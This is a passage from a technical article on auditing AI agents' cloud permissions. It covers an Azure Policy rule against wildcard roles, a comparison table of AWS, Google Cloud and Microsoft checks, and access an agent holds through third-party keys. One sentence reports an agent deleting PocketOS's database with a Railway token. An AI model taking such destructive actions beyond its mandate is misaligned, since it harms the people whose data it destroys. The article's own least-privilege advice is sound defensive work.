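Azure Policy tests resources against rules when somebody creates or changes them, and custom roles count as resources. Unlike AWS's service control policies, a rule can examine the text of the role:

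```json
{
  "mode": "All",
  "policyRule": {
    "if": {
      "allOf": [
        { "field": "type", "equals": "Microsoft.Authorization/roleDefinitions" },
        { "field": "Microsoft.Authorization/roleDefinitions/type", "equals": "CustomRole" },
        {
          "count": {
            "field": "Microsoft.Authorization/roleDefinitions/permissions[*].actions[*]",
            "where": {
              "field": "Microsoft.Authorization/roleDefinitions/permissions[*].actions[*]",
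              "contains": "*"
            }
          },
          "greater": 0
        }
      ]
    },
    "then": { "effect": "audit" }
  }
}
```

With `audit`, the rule reports custom roles that contain an asterisk. Changing the effect to `deny` should make Azure reject new ones, but a team should try this on a test role first. The rule checks `Actions`, which cover administration, but not `DataActions`, which cover reading and writing data. Much of what agents do falls under `DataActions`. The rule also doesn't check built-in roles, including Contributor, which builders choose most often and which allows almost everything. A second rule on role assignments can stop anyone from giving an agent Contributor or Owner.

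### What replaced Entra Permissions Management

Microsoft's Entra Permissions Management compared granted with used permissions on all three clouds. Microsoft says it discontinued the product on 1 October 2025. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) noted that sales ended without a direct replacement. Microsoft recommends its partner Delinea's Privilege Control for Cloud Entitlements, which it describes as comparable and able to cover machine identities. Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's own security product, still flags some over-provisioned identities in a paid plan. The new inactivity policy doesn't replace Entra Permissions Management because it finds idle agents but misses unused permissions on active ones.

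### Five checks on three clouds

In the table, "built in" means the provider supplies the check, and "assembled" means the company has to combine or write parts of it. Each date is when the launch or change happened, if known. Otherwise, the entry describes the situation in autumn 2026.

| Check | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags and ownership | Assembled from service control policies and a tag control (autumn 2026) | Assembled. An agent identity names the agent but no owner (autumn 2026) | Built in. Entra requires a sponsor at creation (autumn 2026) |
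| Wildcards | Built in, as custom policy checks (November 2023, extended June 2024) | Built in for basic roles. Custom roles have no wildcards (autumn 2026) | Assembled with Azure Policy (autumn 2026) |
| Outside exposure | Built in for 15 resource types, missing for AgentCore's (April 2026) | Built in for public buckets and datasets, assembled for other outsiders (autumn 2026) | Assembled from lists of guests and of blueprints from other tenants (autumn 2026) |
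| Unused access | Built in (November 2023) | Built in for service accounts, missing for agent identities (autumn 2026) | Preview for idle agents (autumn 2026). Partner product for unused permissions (since October 2025) |
| Certification | Assembled (autumn 2026) | Assembled. The log records who applied or dismissed a recommendation (autumn 2026) | Built in for access packages, with scheduled reconfirmation of agents in preview (autumn 2026) |

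Microsoft is strongest on who answers for an agent and weakest on what the agent does with its permissions, while AWS is the reverse.

### Access that no provider's tools can see

All five checks concern access that the cloud provider controls. Agents also hold API keys from other companies and connect to outside applications, and those companies decide what each key or connection allows. Microsoft notes that agents have traditionally relied on tools with their own identities in each application. For example, the hosting provider Railway issued the token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database.

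Suppose a refund agent on AWS has permission to read one secret and nothing else. Its role would pass every check in the AWS column because it has no wildcards, outsiders can't assume it, and the agent uses its one permission every day. But the secret is a payment company's API key that lets the agent refund any customer any amount. AWS's log shows that the agent read the secret, but neither the log nor the role shows what the key can do.

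Connected applications hide access in a similar way. If an agent uses a tool server to update a customer record, the server may sign in to the sales system with its own account. The cloud provider can see at most the call to the server, and the sales system records the server's account, not the agent. An agent's access is also split when it works across two clouds. Entra can supply an identity for an agent on Amazon Bedrock, but the sponsor in Entra is responsible for that identity, and the AWS role still needs its own owner.

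The keys an agent uses for outside services need a separate list, which can start with every secret that the cloud's records show the agent's account can read. The list should include who issued each key, what it allows, who owns it and when it expires. The permissions have to come from the issuer's own settings page. Keys in configuration files or prompts won't appear among the secrets, so the reviewer has to ask the builders about those. Where the issuer offers narrower keys, replacing a broad one is usually quicker than trimming a cloud role, because the team can test the new key before withdrawing the old one.
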